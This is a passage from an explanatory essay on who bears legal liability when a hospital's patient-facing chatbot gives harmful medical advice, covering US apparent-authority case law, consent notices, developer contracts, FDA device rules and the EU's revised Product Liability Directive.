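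1. the hospital or the doctor acted in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the doctor worked for the hospital;
2. if the doctor created that impression, the hospital knew and accepted it;
3. the patient relied on the impression while taking ordinary care.

The hospital only has to present itself as the provider of care without telling patients that contractors provide that care. It doesn't have to say outright that the doctor is an employee. The patient must have looked to the hospital for care, rather than to a particular doctor. The claim fails if the patient knew, or should have known, that the doctor was a contractor.

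The court gave two reasons, both close to the idea of borrowed authority. Hospitals spend heavily on advertising to attract patients, and patients rely on a hospital's reputation and naturally assume that the people treating them work for it. In a later case, *York*, the justices upheld a verdict against the Rush hospital in Chicago over an anaesthetist employed by another company. The patient chose Rush because he had heard it had good doctors, and the anaesthetist wore clothing with Rush's logo.

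A patient's mistaken belief isn't enough to make a hospital liable if the hospital did little to cause it. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Yarbrough v. Northwestern Memorial Hospital* (2017), a pregnant woman thought her clinic and the hospital were the same organisation, partly because clinic staff told her she would probably give birth there. The court refused, by four votes to three, to hold the hospital liable for the independent clinic's care, noting that the clinic didn't use the hospital's name, branding or trademark purple. A hospital that links to another company's chatbot is therefore probably safer from such claims than one that puts its own logo on it.

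Apparent authority differs from borrowed authority in that the man with chest pain doesn't have to prove that the logo made him overestimate the chatbot's accuracy. He has to prove only that he reasonably looked to the hospital for care. He could have thought the chatbot was mediocre and used it because it was in the app. The experiments disagree about how much an institution's name raises trust, but that disagreement wouldn't defeat his claim.

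### A chatbot can't be an agent

Apparent authority depends on an agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. Under Illinois Courts' *105.10 Claims Based On Apparent Agency*, an older model jury instruction, jurors who find that the supposed agent isn't liable must also find the hospital not liable for the agent's acts. Software can't be liable, so a hospital could argue that under this instruction it isn't liable for its chatbot's acts either.

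The patient could reply that the apparent agent is the developer, such as K Health for PatientGPT. But he would then have to prove that the developer was negligent, probably using test records he has never seen. Gilbert's case would be a much closer match if the chatbot passed the patient to a telehealth doctor who seemed to work for the hospital but didn't, and that doctor told him to wait.

It seems simpler to argue that the hospital is responsible for its own tool, as it would be for a faulty heart monitor. Air Canada lost when it argued that its chatbot was separate from the company. The patient then doesn't have to prove that anyone was the hospital's agent, but does have to show that the hospital itself was careless.

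Illinois law already has a basis for such a claim. The Gilbert ruling notes that a hospital may also owe patients a duty of its own to review and supervise their care. Super Lawyers' *AI in Healthcare* expects similar claims that hospitals failed to vet or monitor their AI systems. In the chest-pain case, the man's lawyer would want to know whether the hospital had:

- tested the chatbot on chest pain, including conversations in which patients left out a symptom;
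- repeated the tests after the developer changed the model;
- checked whether patients told to wait later came to the emergency room;
- fixed faults it already knew about.

A record like Hartford's could help either side. Testing that found failures in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios shows that the hospital looked for dangers, but also that it knew of some before inviting more patients. The case might depend on what the hospital did between the test and the man's question.

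### What a consent screen changes

A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, a notice that an independent company runs it, and an agreement not to sue have different legal effects. Apparent authority depends mainly on the notice, because a patient who knows that an independent company provides the care can't claim to have thought the hospital did. In Gilbert's case, the hospital's own form weakened its defense by stating that "physicians and employees of the hospital" would treat him.

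The hospital's other statements also matter. Corboy & Demetrio, a law firm that represents patients, complains in its newsletter *MedMal Matters* (2017) that hospitals advertise their care and then disclaim responsibility for it in consent forms. O'Connor, quoted in MedCity News (2026), thinks an AI company's disclaimer might fail if its marketing encouraged patients to treat the chatbot's answers as diagnostic guidance. She also thinks courts are unlikely to blame patients much for trusting a tool presented as authoritative.

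The context and timing of a consent form can also affect its validity, as in an Illinois appeals ruling described by the law firm HeplerBroom. The man with chest pain may have accepted the app's terms two years earlier, when he wanted to look up a vaccination date. A notice shown just before he described his symptoms would be stronger evidence that he understood, though someone frightened by chest pain may tap "agree" without reading it.

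An AI label like the one California requires wouldn't settle who is liable, because a patient can learn from it that software wrote the reply but not whether the hospital stands behind it. A notice naming an outside company could protect the hospital from an apparent authority claim without making the answers safer. It shouldn't protect a hospital that chose the chatbot carelessly, since that failure would be the hospital's own.

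### How contracts divide the cost

A contract between the hospital and the developer determines which of them bears the loss after the patient is paid. The court in Gilbert's case, quoting a Georgia ruling, said that appearances "speak much louder than the words" of private contracts that the public never sees.

In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault When AI Fails in Health Care*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello suggests that hospitals use licensing contracts to make developers bear a fair share of liability, and negotiate away disclaimers that shift it to users. NSO's presentation also recommends that hospitals bargain for information that helps them monitor the system, and for the developer to cover the hospital's losses (an indemnity) and carry adequate insurance.

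Suppose the hospital pays the man $600,000 and the developer has promised to cover up to $250,000 of any loss its software causes. The hospital then bears $350,000. If the developer is a small company without insurance, it may be unable to pay anything, and the hospital could bear the whole amount.

How liability is split also affects who works to prevent errors. A hospital whose losses are fully covered has less reason to check conversations, and a developer that pays nothing has less reason to improve its product. It makes sense for each to pay for the faults it can prevent. The developer could pay for errors caused by an untested model update, and the hospital for those caused by outdated instructions it supplied. But a single bad answer may have both causes, and the two sides would need a record of the software version, the instructions and the conversation to identify them.

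### Is a patient chatbot a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. In 2016, Congress created an exception for some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the FDA's current guidance on this exception, issued on 6 January 2026. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must allow the professional to review the basis for its recommendation.

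A chatbot that advises patients can't meet the condition about health professionals, so CITI Program, which provides research and compliance training, describes decision support for patients as "generally device territory". But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance covers only tools for health professionals, not those for patients. The FDA also said it would ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, but that doesn't help a hospital whose chatbot advises patients directly.

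A chatbot that doesn't qualify for the exception is a device only if it has a medical purpose. The table gives a reasonable reading of the rules for different functions, though the FDA could disagree.

| What the chatbot does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Books appointments or answers billing questions | Not a device |
| Gives general advice on sleep or exercise | Probably outside active regulation as a low-risk wellness product |
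| Explains a patient's test result | Unclear: depends on whether it interprets the result or suggests what to do |
| Tells someone with chest pain whether to seek care | Probably a device |

Regulators treat wellness products more lightly, but ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies seeking that treatment to avoid features that could imply diagnosis or medical management. Advice about chest pain is well outside the wellness category. It is also urgent, and JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that software for time-critical decisions remains subject to device regulation even when clinicians use it. A disclaimer that the app "does not diagnose" is unlikely to change this if the chatbot tells people how soon they need a doctor.

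### The EU's new product liability rules

A patient in the European Union may soon have an easier claim. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. As Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

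The hospital's logo could matter even more under the directive than in Illinois, because a "manufacturer" includes anyone who presents themselves as a product's maker by putting their name or trademark on it. The hospital, the chatbot's developer and the company that made a defective language model could each be liable for the full loss, and could then recover money from one another. A contract cannot limit what the hospital owes the patient.

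A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the product was presented, how people could foreseeably use it and the needs of its intended users. A hospital that advertises its chatbot as a trusted medical assistant may therefore raise the standard the chatbot has to meet. A warning not to use it in an emergency could lower the standard, but the hospital can easily foresee that people with chest pain will use it anyway.

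The directive also helps patients get evidence. Once the man has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the hospital to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. If the hospital does not, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the man shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity. The hospital can try to rebut either presumption.

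A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use that defence if a software update under its control caused the defect. If a chatbot tests well but becomes dangerous after an update, as Tessa did when its supplier added generative AI, the earlier results wouldn't protect the manufacturer.

The directive compensates only for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, so it wouldn't help someone who lost a benefit because of a government chatbot. It covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they're free, and a public hospital could argue that its chatbot wasn't supplied that way. A manufacturer might also argue that the software worked and only its information was wrong, since the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's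 Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice. But a chatbot generates its advice for the person asking, so a court could reasonably treat bad advice as a fault in the software.

The new rules cover only products that first go on sale or come into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.) Many existing chatbots will therefore stay under the old law at first, and courts may have to decide when an update is large enough to make a chatbot a new product.

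Not all national laws are ready. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs and 12 other countries had drafts. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December. The rules will also vary somewhat. In Finland, for example, a manufacturer can be liable even for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

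The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules and a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

### Would liability lead to more testing?

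The case for liability is that it makes hospitals pay for harm they could have prevented. But this works only if enough injured patients win. Suppose that a chatbot's mistakes about chest pain seriously injure three patients a year, at a cost of $500,000 each, and that $300,000 of testing would prevent two of those injuries. The testing is clearly worthwhile, since it prevents $1 million of harm. If only one injured patient in ten wins full compensation, however, it saves the hospital just

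2 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $100,000

If four in ten patients win, testing saves the hospital $400,000, which gives it a financial reason to test. (All these figures are invented.) The EU's disclosure rules and presumptions could therefore encourage testing more than a higher award for the few patients who win. But they might also discourage some hospitals from looking for faults, because the results could become evidence. A duty to test would reduce that risk, because having no results would also count against a hospital.

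Liability could also make a chatbot too cautious. A patient who has a heart attack after being wrongly told to wait may sue, while one sent to the emergency room for a strained muscle usually just pays the bill. If a missed emergency costs $500,000 and a visit costs $1,500, sending a patient is worthwhile when the chance of an emergency is above 0.3%. Sending 1,000 patients who each have a 0.1% chance would cost $1.5 million and prevent about one $500,000 injury. The hospital might still send them, since it would avoid a lawsuit and might earn money from the visits.

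The chatbot could instead refuse to discuss symptoms, or the hospital could withdraw it. Some patients would then call a nurse, which might be safer. Others would ask nobody, or would ask a commercial chatbot, which can't see their records or book an appointment. The hospital would avoid liability, but these patients could be worse off.

Even well-designed liability rules wouldn't help patients judge which answers to trust. But they could make the chatbot more accurate, so that it better deserves the trust patients already place in it. That would be useful because people who rely on a hospital's name may never read its warnings. When courts judge whether a hospital monitored its chatbot properly, they should ask both how many emergencies the chatbot missed and how many people it sent to the emergency room unnecessarily, so that they don't reward excessive caution.
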